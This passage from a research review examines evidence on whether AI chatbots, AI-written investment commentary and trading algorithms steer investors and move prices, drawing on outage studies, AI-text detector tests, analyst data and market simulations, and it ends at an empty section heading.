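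Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT also produced evidence from individual accounts, which the outage studies lack. Even-Tov and colleagues reportedly found that during the ban, the investments within people's portfolios became more correlated and the portfolios became more volatile. ChatGPT had apparently been helping these investors diversify. This is evidence that it was not pushing investors strongly into one sector, at least among Italians using the early 2023 version.

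Other researchers compare trading before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, describes a study co-authored by Xiumin Martin of Washington University in St. Louis. In that study, individuals' trading around earnings calls became more like that of institutions after the launch. Koziatek also cites work by Chang and colleagues, in which individuals' trades became more closely aligned with the sentiment AI assigns to company information.

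Such alignment would appear if individuals were following AI, but also if they had become better at reading earnings calls by other means. A good reader's view of whether the news is favourable will often match a good model's output. Before-and-after comparisons are also weaker evidence than outages, because much else changed after late 2022, including interest rates and enthusiasm for AI companies.

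The market may instead influence what chatbots tell investors. HEC Paris describes a study by Ecker, Li and Wu of more than 1.7 million stock-related queries on a large Chinese platform. According to He, the sentiment of the platform's answers correlated with abnormal returns on the same day. Wu told CUHK Business School that generative AI echoes existing market sentiment and has no independent influence on trading, but that users who trust the answers may still act on them and push up the price. A same-day correlation can't show which influenced the other, because a rising share price generates favourable news for the chatbot to summarise.

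### Influence that an outage doesn't interrupt

Outage studies detect only the uses of AI that require the chatbot during the outage. An investor who asked ChatGPT for a portfolio in January and buys the same funds every month will keep buying them during an outage in June. An outage may also delay a trade without preventing it, as when someone who meant to buy a semiconductor share at two o'clock buys it at four. The study behind the 5.6% figure reports what happened during the outages but not whether the missing trades came later, so some of them may only have been postponed.

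Investors can depend on AI in ways that their trades don't show. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, tracked automated cryptocurrency traders on the Ethereum blockchain, where both new trading programs and the trades of existing ones are public. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to 67% of its usual level, while existing programs kept trading as before. A researcher who examined only the trades would have concluded that these traders didn't depend on AI, although they were using it to write their programs.

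Users can also switch to another chatbot. If they move from ChatGPT to Gemini and get similar advice, an outage will barely change their trades even if AI strongly influences them. He therefore regards the estimates as a lower bound. That interpretation is reasonable for the effect of losing access, but it doesn't correct the estimates for calm days or a drift in trading.

The outages in both main studies also ended by December 2024. Individuals have since adopted AI more widely, and some now let agents place their trades. An outage today might reduce trading more than those outages did.

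### A test for sectors

None of these studies establishes that money moved toward a particular sector. In He's study, shares in the same industry moved together more closely while ChatGPT was available, but that result would look the same whether investors were buying technology shares, selling them or switching between the two. The study's measures of order imbalance do show whether investors were buying more than they sold, but He does not report them by sector.

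*When Machines Disagree* comes closest to the missing test, because it connects the output of particular models to trading. Cheng, Hu and Li asked six models to score how news headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect companies' shares. The scores often differed, and the shares with the most disagreement went on to earn lower returns, possibly because optimists had bought them while pessimists found it hard to bet against them. This relationship was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors were acting on the models' assessments. Individuals also bought and sold more when the models disagreed more, but the balance between buying and selling changed little. To study steering, researchers would have to replace the measure of disagreement about headlines with a measure of preference for a sector.

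Such a test would ask whether individuals' net buying of the sectors a model prefers weakens when that model is unavailable. Researchers would first measure the model's tilt toward each sector, using answers recorded before the outage. They would then calculate individuals' order imbalance in each sector, during the outage and at the same times on ordinary days, and estimate:

order imbalance = sector's usual level + effect of the day + β × (outage × tilt)

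The outage term is 1 when the model is down and 0 otherwise. If investors follow the model's preferences, β should be negative, because buying should fall most in the sectors the model favors most. Suppose that during outages, order imbalance falls from +6% to +4% in the preferred sectors and from +1% to +0.5% in the others. The drop is 1.5 points larger in the preferred sectors, and that difference is the estimated effect of losing the model's tilt. A calm day that reduced buying equally in every sector would not change this estimate, which would remove one of the main doubts about He's results.

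Most of the data needed to study this already exist. Carlin and colleagues' daily record of stock recommendations could be used to measure the tilts in those recommendations, and Wu's archive lists 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. Researchers would need to pick out the failures that affected chatbots, because many incidents involved only developers' tools.

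The small number of outages is a bigger obstacle. Suppose users of one chatbot make 6% of individuals' trades, and their net buying leans toward the preferred sectors by 10 points more than other investors' does. Removing their trades would change the overall gap between sectors by 0.6 points. If that gap typically varies by 5 points from day to day, a study of 21 outages with five comparison days each would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.3 points. Detecting a change of 0.6 points would take about 650 outages, or about 70 if users leaned by 30 points. Existing records might therefore be enough to detect a strong tilt, but a mild one could go unnoticed for years.

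Using several providers would add outages and make the test more convincing. If ChatGPT tends to recommend semiconductor stocks and Claude tends to recommend health care stocks, an outage at each should affect a different sector, a pattern that a single market event is unlikely to produce. When several providers fail at once, users are also less able to switch to another chatbot. LeCompte (2026) reports in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that Lu, Xu and Vulicevic have already classified outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this way to study reactions to news. However, simultaneous failures often have a shared cause. Among the disruptions at model developers for which Wu found a stated cause, 27% were due to a problem at a cloud supplier, which might also stop a broker's app from working.

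## What does AI-written research do to investor opinion, and can it be recognised?

The best commercial detectors recognise fully AI-written text with few mistakes, but they can't tell whose opinion it expresses. The effect of AI-written research on investors depends on where they read it. Readers of an edited research site disagreed less after AI-written articles, while AI-written posts on an open forum preceded stronger contagion of mood and more extreme price jumps. Professional analysts whose data supplier added AI wrote broader reports but made less accurate forecasts. None of these studies tests whether AI-assisted research favours particular sectors.

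### How detectors work

An AI text detector estimates the probability that an AI system wrote a text. Early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Perplexity is higher when the words in a text are less probable. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, perplexity would be 10, and at 1 in 50 it would be 50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Burstiness is the variation in perplexity from one sentence to the next. People mix plain sentences with surprising ones, so their writing usually has higher burstiness.

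Perplexity and burstiness have a weakness in finance, because risk warnings and legal boilerplate are predictable whoever writes them. Leading detectors now use classifiers, programs that learn to tell human from AI text using large collections of both. GPTZero, which several finance studies use, started with perplexity and burstiness but dropped both in autumn 2023, according to its page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* Some later research still describes it as using them.

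A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four AI models. Pangram, a commercial product, made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai did somewhat worse, especially on texts under 50 words and on AI text that another program had disguised. RoBERTa, a free detector, often did no better than guessing. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

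A newer test by the research group Epoch AI used 2026 models and the detector versions available in June 2026. The three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of passages that the models wrote from a short, plain instruction. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Analysts' reports may resemble scientific writing more than blogs or fiction, and a bank could easily give a model its own past reports to imitate. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 human passages, but their true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%. It could be higher still, because the passages came from only 99 authors.

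None of these passages came from investment research. To test GPTZero on financial text, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, collected 1,000 investor articles and posts written before ChatGPT existed and had several models turn old *Wall Street Journal* stories into posts in the same styles. GPTZero classified 98% of the texts correctly. This is good evidence that it can distinguish text written entirely by a person from text written entirely by a model, but the test did not include mixed text, such as a report that an analyst drafts and then asks AI to improve.

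### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when AI text is rare. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 reports. A detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones will flag 95 AI reports and 18 human reports. The table compares this detector with a classifier that OpenAI released in 2023 and later withdrew. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, that tool caught 26% of AI text in OpenAI's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

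| Detector | AI reports flagged (of 100) | Human reports flagged (of 900) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 2% false alarms | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26 | 81 | 24% |

The share of correct flags falls as AI text becomes rarer. If AI wrote 30 of the 1,000 reports, the better detector would flag about 28 of them and about 19 reports written by humans, so about 40% of its flags would be wrong. A regulator shouldn't accuse an individual author on that basis.

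The detector is more useful for estimating how much AI text there is in total, because the user can correct for known error rates:

AI share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the first example, the detector flags 11.3% of reports, and the formula gives the correct share of (0.113 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 10%. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the type of text being tested. With a 2% false alarm rate, a flagged share of 2.5% would imply that AI wrote only about 0.5% of the texts.

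Detector errors also make the measured difference between AI and human writing smaller than the real one. Suppose AI reports are really 10 points more positive in tone. If the errors are unrelated to tone, researchers using the better detector would measure a gap of about 8.4 points, because some reports labelled AI would be written by humans and a few labelled human would be written by AI. Researchers using OpenAI's old classifier would measure a gap of only 1.6 points and might conclude that AI made no difference.

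### Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets

Hirshleifer and colleagues used GPTZero to compare two places where American investors discuss shares. Seeking Alpha is a subscription site that pays its authors, and its editors review every article before publication. WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum known for jokes and risky trades. Nobody reviews posts there in advance, and one person may run several accounts, so it is also an easy place to plant content. The sample covers December 2022 to December 2024 and contains 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments.

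On Seeking Alpha, the share of writing flagged as AI-generated rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's launch to 13.7% in late 2023, then fell to about 3% after the site banned AI writing. On WallStreetBets, it rose slowly to about 7% by the end of 2024. The near-zero share before ChatGPT's launch suggests that the detector rarely mistakes human writing of this kind for AI writing, since it would otherwise have flagged more of the earlier text.

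Companies used AI less in their own filings. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite work by Blankespoor, deHaan and Li, who found the highest rates of AI use, 2.5% to 4.5% in 2024, in the forms that companies file before selling new securities. These forms are full of legal boilerplate, so figures this low are reliable only if the false alarm rate is very low. Blankespoor, deHaan and Li did test GPTZero on financial reports.

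On Seeking Alpha, AI use was 22% higher when an author covered a company for the first time in six months, and it was also higher for companies that had little news or few analysts covering them. On WallStreetBets, AI use was unrelated to how much information was available, but it was 44% to 55% higher after individual investors had bought a stock heavily.

On Seeking Alpha, disagreement among readers fell 10% after AI-written articles, as measured by how widely the tone of comments varied over the following ten days. The articles may have settled open questions, or they may have given many readers the same view, right or wrong. The returns fit the first explanation better. Compared with a human article, an AI article whose tone was one standard deviation more positive preceded a return 0.35 percentage points higher over the next five trading days, with no reversal in the following week.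 Part of that gap comes from the human authors, whose positive articles preceded slightly lower returns.

On WallStreetBets, AI-written posts had no significant effect on disagreement, but the tone of comments followed the tone of AI-written posts two to three times as closely as the tone of human-written posts. Hirshleifer and colleagues call this sentiment contagion. In the abstract of a later version (Hirshleifer et al., 2026), they also link AI-assisted content on the forum to emotionality. The tone of AI-written posts on the forum did not predict returns.

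AI posts on WallStreetBets also preceded higher trading volume, greater volatility and more "lottery-like" returns. A lottery event in this study is a share's largest daily gain in 21 trading days that also ranks in the top tenth of all shares. The odds of such an event rose by 44% in the five trading days after an AI post. On Seeking Alpha, they fell by 28.5%, though this is significant only at the 10% level.

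AI may not have caused the jumps. Users wrote with AI more often after a surge of buying, when a share is already more likely to make an extreme move. The study controls for the past month's returns and volatility, but these may not fully capture what happened in the previous three days. AI posts were also rare, appearing in only 0.18% of share-day combinations in the WallStreetBets sample. They could strongly affect a few shares while barely affecting the flow of money between sectors.

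### Seeking Alpha's ban on AI writing

Seeking Alpha's AI ban lets researchers observe a platform as AI text arrives and then mostly disappears. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 articles on the site. Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and this difference reversed sharply once the site restricted AI.

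Investors reacted less to an AI article than to a human one. Bradshaw and colleagues compared trading volume in the ten minutes before and after publication, and found that it rose by 15.6% for human articles and 8.0% for AI articles. AI articles also received fewer comments, and editors were less likely to feature them. The reaction was stronger when the author had at least 18 months' experience on the site, so the author's knowledge still mattered.

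This result and Hirshleifer and colleagues' finding that AI articles contained useful information can both be true, because the two studies measure different periods. If readers discount AI articles at first, useful information in them will reach prices slowly, and the articles' tone will then predict returns over the following week. The two samples overlap heavily, so the studies are not independent tests.

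Bradshaw and colleagues also found a benefit for the market as a whole. While AI use was at its peak, the share of companies that Seeking Alpha's authors covered rose from roughly 40% to 47%, and many of the additions were small companies that had attracted little research. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved by 5% to 6%. By contrast, when Carlin and colleagues asked chatbots to choose shares, they favoured large companies with heavy news coverage. Using AI to write about an obscure company the author has already chosen spreads attention more widely, but asking it which company to write about may concentrate attention.

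### Professional analysts

Analysts at banks and brokers reach investors who control far more money than most forum readers do. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied the launch of Mercury, an AI platform that the data supplier FactSet gave its subscribers in December 2023. Analysts can ask Mercury questions in ordinary language and have it find data and draw charts. Because reports usually name their data sources, the researchers needed no AI detector to identify those that cited FactSet. They compared how these reports and others changed after the launch, using 46,853 observations from 21 brokers between 2022 and 2024.

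After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on about 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods, relative to the comparison group. Analysts also responded to earnings announcements more quickly. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate compared with those of other analysts covering the same company. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different method, found a 59% rise in forecast errors, so it is more certain that accuracy fell than how much it fell.

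Xue and colleagues argue that Mercury gave analysts more information than they had time to combine. Reports contained more conflicting signals after the launch, and accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. The individual signals still predicted later earnings as well as before, which counts against the idea that AI had filled the reports with errors. When the researchers gave the same signals and other company data to a statistical program, its forecasts did not get worse. But the program was trained partly on data from after some of the forecasts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

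Citing FactSet doesn't prove that an analyst used Mercury, and other analysts may have used ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues found no similar changes in reports that cited rival data suppliers, which makes an industry-wide trend less likely. But analysts chose whether to use FactSet, and that choice may have changed for reasons that also affected their forecasts.

Evidence from Italy's ban on ChatGPT suggests the opposite. Bertomeu and colleagues found that losing the chatbot reduced Italian analysts' capacity to process information, which suggests it had been helping them. Xue and colleagues reconcile the results by distinguishing between the tools. A general chatbot mostly saves time on routine work and leaves more attention for judgement, whereas Mercury adds material that the analyst still has to check and weigh.

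Research on brokers' own AI investments is also more favourable. *AI-powered Analysts* (Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu) found that analysts at brokers with greater AI integration made more accurate earnings forecasts. *Beyond Automation* (Shanthikumar and Yoo) found that analysts at banks that invested in AI forecast sooner after annual reports, took part in more earnings calls and expanded into new companies and industries. Their forecasts were also further from what others expected, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were making all analysts think alike. However, an earlier version of the study measured AI investment by hiring from 2010 to 2019, before chatbots were available, so some of this evidence concerns older kinds of AI.

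Shanthikumar and Yoo report similar results for one generative tool, Morgan Stanley's AskResearchGPT. According to Markets Media's *Morgan Stanley Research Launches AskResearchGPT* (2024), the tool helps staff search and summarise the bank's own research, which runs to more than 70,000 reports a year. A tool like this could make one bank's analysts more like each other and less like analysts elsewhere, because they would all draw on the same house views.

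Some companies publish share research without using an analyst. eFinancialCareers quotes a firm called AIBNKO, which says it produces and distributes its research "entirely without human intervention". Any bias in the model behind such a service would reach readers without an analyst to question it.

### Does AI make research more optimistic?

Analysts tend to be too optimistic about the companies they cover, and AI seems to reduce this bias. Kimbrough and colleagues identify lower optimism bias as one of the main reasons forecasts improved at brokers with more AI. Xue and colleagues' finding of more mixed signals fits with this, because a report with more bad news alongside the good is less one-sided.

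In investor commentary, by contrast, Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI text was generally more positive than human text, judging by its balance of positive and negative words. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared a language model's replies to real WallStreetBets posts with replies written by people. A scoring model read each post, with and without a reply, and estimated the probability that the share would rise. On average, the AI reply raised this estimate by 0.03 and the human replies lowered it by 0.23. The AI replies were more bullish even when the post was bearish, so the model wasn't simply agreeing with the user.

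Most of that gap arose because people criticised one another's ideas harshly, while the AI replies barely changed the score. Asking the model to respond as a professional investor narrowed the gap by only about 14%. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the AI replies and was also the main model used to score them. Balasubramaniam and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with the version of Mistral from before it was trained as a chat assistant. The two scorers agreed that 38.9% of AI replies and 17.3% of human replies made the outlook more positive.

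That earlier version of the model also wrote less bullish replies than the chat assistant. This is better evidence that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it more optimistic than the sector experiments offered. It still doesn't explain why a model would prefer one sector to another.

The findings on analysts and on commentary are compatible because Kimbrough and colleagues studied forecasts, which later earnings can prove wrong, while the other two studies measured tone. An analyst could use AI both to produce a more cautious forecast and to write a more cheerful report around it. Investors who read the report but skipped the forecast would come away more optimistic.

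### Who wrote it and who decided

A search for AI-written text can miss the uses of AI that matter most for steering, because AI can influence a recommendation without writing the report. If an analyst asks a chatbot which sector to recommend, accepts the answer and writes every word personally, a good detector will pass the report. The same detector will flag a report by an analyst who spent a month studying semiconductor makers, decided to recommend them, and then had a chatbot write up the notes, even though AI had no influence on that recommendation.

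Jabarian and Imas point out that detectors can't yet reliably tell whether a model wrote a whole text, rephrased a non-native speaker's draft, or corrected the grammar. Even if a report's recommendation did come from AI, it may be right, or readers may ignore it.

Comparing all AI-written research with all human research would also be misleading, because authors use AI to write about some kinds of companies more than others. If they used it mostly for fast-growing technology companies, AI text would look biased toward technology even if it described every company exactly as a person would.

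### Comparing tone by sector

A better test would compare AI-assisted and other research on the same companies, before and after analysts gained access to AI. Researchers would score the tone of each report from −1 to 1 and average the scores by sector. The figures below are invented:

| Reports | Tone before | Tone after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors, analysts who gained AI | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.12 |
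| Semiconductors, other analysts | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| Food, analysts who gained AI | 0.10 | 0.13 | +0.03 |
| Food, other analysts | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |

Good news about semiconductors would affect both groups of analysts, so subtracting the second row from the first removes its effect and leaves a change of 0.06. The same subtraction for food leaves 0.01, which estimates how much more positive AI makes reports in general. The difference, 0.05, is the extra optimism about semiconductors relative to food.

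That extra optimism might be justified, so the researchers would then check the earnings forecasts in the same reports. Suppose analysts with AI expect a semiconductor maker to earn $5.20 a share and the others expect $5.00. If the company earns $5.30, the analysts with AI were closer. But one good year for the industry would make even unfounded optimism look right, so the test needs several years of results, including some in which the sector disappointed.

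Companies in the same sector also tend to surprise analysts in the same direction. If the correlation between their surprises is 0.3, 50 semiconductor makers in one quarter provide about as much information as three independent companies, by the correction used earlier for paraphrased questions.

It is better to divide reports by the date a broker or data supplier introduced an AI tool than by a detector's result, because the date also accounts for analysts who take advice from AI but write the reports themselves. Xue and colleagues' data already include most of what the test requires: the reports, their positive and negative signals, the date of Mercury's launch and the companies' later earnings. Their finding that the signals remained equally predictive is for all sectors combined, so it could hide one sector in which positive signals had become too common.

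Seeking Alpha's ban allows the same test in reverse. If AI had made articles about technology too positive, the difference in tone should have shrunk after December 2023 among authors who had used AI and kept writing for the site. The test would probably understate the effect in both settings, because analysts read one another's work and those without AI may adopt the views of those who have it.

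## Do trading algorithms push prices in the same direction?

Trading algorithms have moved prices in the same direction several times, because they followed similar rules or held the same shares. The best-documented episodes lasted from minutes to days, and none is known to have steered money toward a particular sector. In simulations, AI traders produce similar episodes and some new kinds, but researchers lack the data to look for them in real markets.

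### Three earlier episodes

In the 1980s many large investors used portfolio insurance, a formula for limiting losses. Under the formula, they had to sell shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as the market fell, and to sell more the further it fell. Kohli puts the amount managed this way in October 1987 at $60–90 billion. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%.

Kohli also calculates how much a rule like this amplifies a fall in prices. Suppose each fall triggers enough selling to cause another fall half as large. A 1% fall then leads to falls of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2%. If each fall is 80% as large as the one before, the total is 5%, and at 100% it has no limit. The calculation assumes that prices fall in proportion to the amount sold.

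The presidential task force that investigated the crash found from trading records that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, with three of them accounting for most of the sales. The records could not show how far the market would have fallen without these sales. Share prices also fell sharply in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance, so it can't explain the whole crash.

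In August 2007, quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost heavily over several days while the main share indices moved little. The firms had built their models separately and in secret, but using them had led the firms to buy many of the same shares. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo couldn't see what the funds owned, so they used price data to simulate a simple strategy of the kind the funds ran. Each day it bought shares that had lagged the market the day before and bet against shares that had beaten it. The strategy lost about 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio in a hurry, which reduced the value of similar portfolios and led other funds to sell too.

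The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much shorter. American share indices dropped 5–6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. US regulators traced the fall partly to a fund company's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of index futures. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these futures. Because they kept their holdings small, they quickly resold the futures to one another, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster. Investigators could reconstruct this because they had records of every trade by account. A later study of the same records found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader whose spoofing they said had contributed to the crash.

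### Traders that learn not to compete

The programs in these episodes followed strategies that people had designed. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether programs that find their own strategies by trial and error (reinforcement learning) would compete with one another.

Traders with the same information can earn more by holding back. Suppose two traders know that a share usually worth $100 is now worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1:

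| Shares bought | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each (competition) | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 each (cartel) | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 (first trader cheats) | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both traders do better as a cartel than as competitors, but each has an incentive to cheat. People usually need to talk to keep a cartel going.

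In the simulations, each program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The program usually places the order with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one to gain experience. It receives the share's current value and the previous round's value and price, and it can't communicate with the other program. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and scored profits from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example above, a profit of $17,000 for each program would score 0.5.

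The average score was above 0 at every level of noise (random buying and selling by other investors) and was highest when noise was very low or very high. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the programs as colluding only at those two extremes.

When noise is low, the threat of punishment keeps profits up. A price of $107.50 instead of $106 shows that a program has bought too much, and the others learn to respond with larger orders. A program that cheats gains $2,250 once, then loses $2,000 in every round of competition that follows, so two such rounds make cheating unprofitable. The researchers tested this after the programs had finished learning by adding a burst of random trading that moved the price as cheating would. The programs began trading more aggressively, although none of them had cheated.

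With a lot of noise, the programs can no longer detect cheating from the price, and a shared learning error drives their behavior instead. Suppose one program buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, and random buying pushes the price up to $115. The first program loses $13,500, but would have lost only $4,500 with an order of 3,000 shares. After enough losses like this, it stops placing large orders, so it never discovers that they are profitable on average. Good luck doesn't have the opposite effect, because a program repeats an order that did well until its luck evens out. Both programs therefore settle on small orders and earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

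Under either mechanism, the programs trade in the same direction but too cautiously. In the example, the price rises to $106 instead of $108 when the share is worth $112. If real traders behaved like this, good news about a sector would raise its share prices too little. A shared tilt toward the sector would instead push those prices too high.

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second of US trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, doubts that trading firms train programs for that long and notes that market conditions would change in the meantime. Firms could train programs faster in a simulated market, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation represented their rivals. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI carry over to real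 markets more easily than experiments on people, because a program can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That is true, but the simulated market may still be unrealistic.

The simulated speculators also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't essential to it. Other researchers have found something similar with different programs. At a conference recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the economist Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which price-setting algorithms usually didn't reach the most competitive prices.

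Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which implies a secret agreement that these programs never made. The lack of an agreement matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't change the effect on prices.

### Bubbles aimed at trend followers

In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's later work, the programs can plan, so they consider how today's trades will affect tomorrow's prices. The simulated market now also includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and investors with limited means to trade against mispricing.

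When good news arrives, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the share's true value. The rise attracts trend followers, and the programs then sell to them at the inflated price. After bad news, they do the reverse. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this coordination should be difficult. Once the bubble is large, each program has an incentive to sell before the others. And if one program departs from the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more complex set of price triggers.

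This result is closer to steering than the earlier one because money flows into a share that is already overpriced. It occurred in the simulation when trend following was strong. AI advice could strengthen trend following, since language models tend to expect recent returns to continue and to recommend shares that have already risen. But the simulation did not include AI advisers, so this connection is only a hypothesis.

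### A simulated market of AI wealth advisers

The AI wealth advisers in Kohli's simulation follow fixed rules, with some settings taken from measurements of real language models. Each agent's work has four steps:

1. It forms a view of each of 20 shares. The view combines an opinion common to all AI providers, one specific to the client's provider and one personal to the client. The agent also expects recent returns to continue to some extent.
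2. It sets a target portfolio, which starts from the client's standard mix and leans toward the shares it favours. It updates the target only when the client talks to it, and clients do so more often after large market moves.
3. It checks the portfolio's risk every day. Half the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility passes a limit, and 30% halve them when the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
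4. It trades immediately if any holding is more than half a percentage point from its target.

The simulation adds the effect of these trades to the real returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. At present provider concentration, the agents' views amount to only about two independent opinions, or 2.7 when calculated using providers' shares of business spending.

In the simulation, moving the agents from completely independent views to a single provider did not increase market-wide selling. Kohli measures such selling by how far the agents' own trades push down the market index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Other runs at 5% gave about 1.9%, so the exact levels are uncertain.

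An agent that favours one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared views crowd money into some securities and out of others, with little effect on the total. When Kohli let agents act more strongly on their views, the largest price distortions between shares grew from 3.27% to 4.45%, while the worst-case fall in the index barely changed. Risk rules, by contrast, make many agents sell across all their holdings at the same time. The agents caused a worst-case fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the one caused by a traditional robo-adviser that had identical views but reviewed its clients monthly, on different dates.

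Crowding is the more relevant result for sector steering, but the model has no sectors. Its agents' opinions also vary randomly around a neutral average, so they don't favour any share permanently. The experiment therefore can't show what a lasting tilt towards technology shares would do.

Provider concentration did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli made the agents of a single provider too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider made the same mistake, having more providers gave no protection.

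### The fragility index and the remedies

Kohli proposes an index that a regulator could calculate from the agents' total trading and public prices:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is how much the agents' net trading varies from day to day, as a fraction of market volume. Y measures how strongly trades move prices, and κ is the size of each further fall relative to the one before, as in the portfolio insurance example. If σ is 1%, s is 4%, Y is 1 and κ is 0.2, the index is 25. If s rises fourfold, the index doubles.

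To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 markets with different settings. In 80 markets set aside for the test, the index from the first half of each simulation predicted 56% of the variation in worst-case falls in the second half. The agents' share of the market predicted 23%, and provider concentration predicted none. The average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with a typical worst-case fall of 0.87%. Leaving out κ did not change the accuracy.

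The test favours the index because the formula and the simulated markets use the same rule for how trades move prices, while real markets may follow a different rule. The index also covers only market-wide selling, so a regulator worried about one sector would need similar statistics for individual shares.

Kohli then tested several remedies in markets where agents managed 5% of the total. Client welfare in the table is the yearly return after trading costs, adjusted for risk:

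| Remedy | Change in worst-case fall | Change in client welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | 0% | +0.03 points |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | +0.41 points |
| Strong random noise added to views | +12% | −2.26 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% | −0.02 points |
| Cap on agents' trading when it surges | −35% | 0.00 points |
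| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 points |

Varying the limits worked best for risk rules based on volatility, while slower trading worked best for those based on losses. The gain in client welfare from combining the remedies is uncertain, but the simulations show no clear harm.

Kohli also recommends a greater variety of models to reduce crowding in individual securities, but the simulations support this only modestly. With ten equally popular providers, distortions between shares shrank by a statistically insignificant 1%, or by 5% when agents acted more strongly on their views. More personalised views reduced the distortions by 10%, or by 15% when agents acted more strongly.

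The result for the combined remedies is the most robust, since they reduced the worst-case fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. The absence of a runaway crash is much less certain because it depends on the assumption that quadrupling sales only doubles the price move. When Kohli made price moves proportional to selling and gave every agent risk rules, the worst-case fall rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market grew from 5% to 20%. In another test, where other traders withdrew more sharply during stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed. At the Atlanta Fed's conference, the investor Paul Kedrosky described a different simulation in which AI traders with about 6% of the market were enough to make the market move in step, but he gave few details of how the simulation worked.

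The size of the selling also depends on how many real AI advisers use automatic risk rules, which nobody has measured. The simulation leaves out professional traders who anticipate the agents' orders and could cushion or deepen a fall. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 fall slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point.

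### Do differences between firms prevent this?

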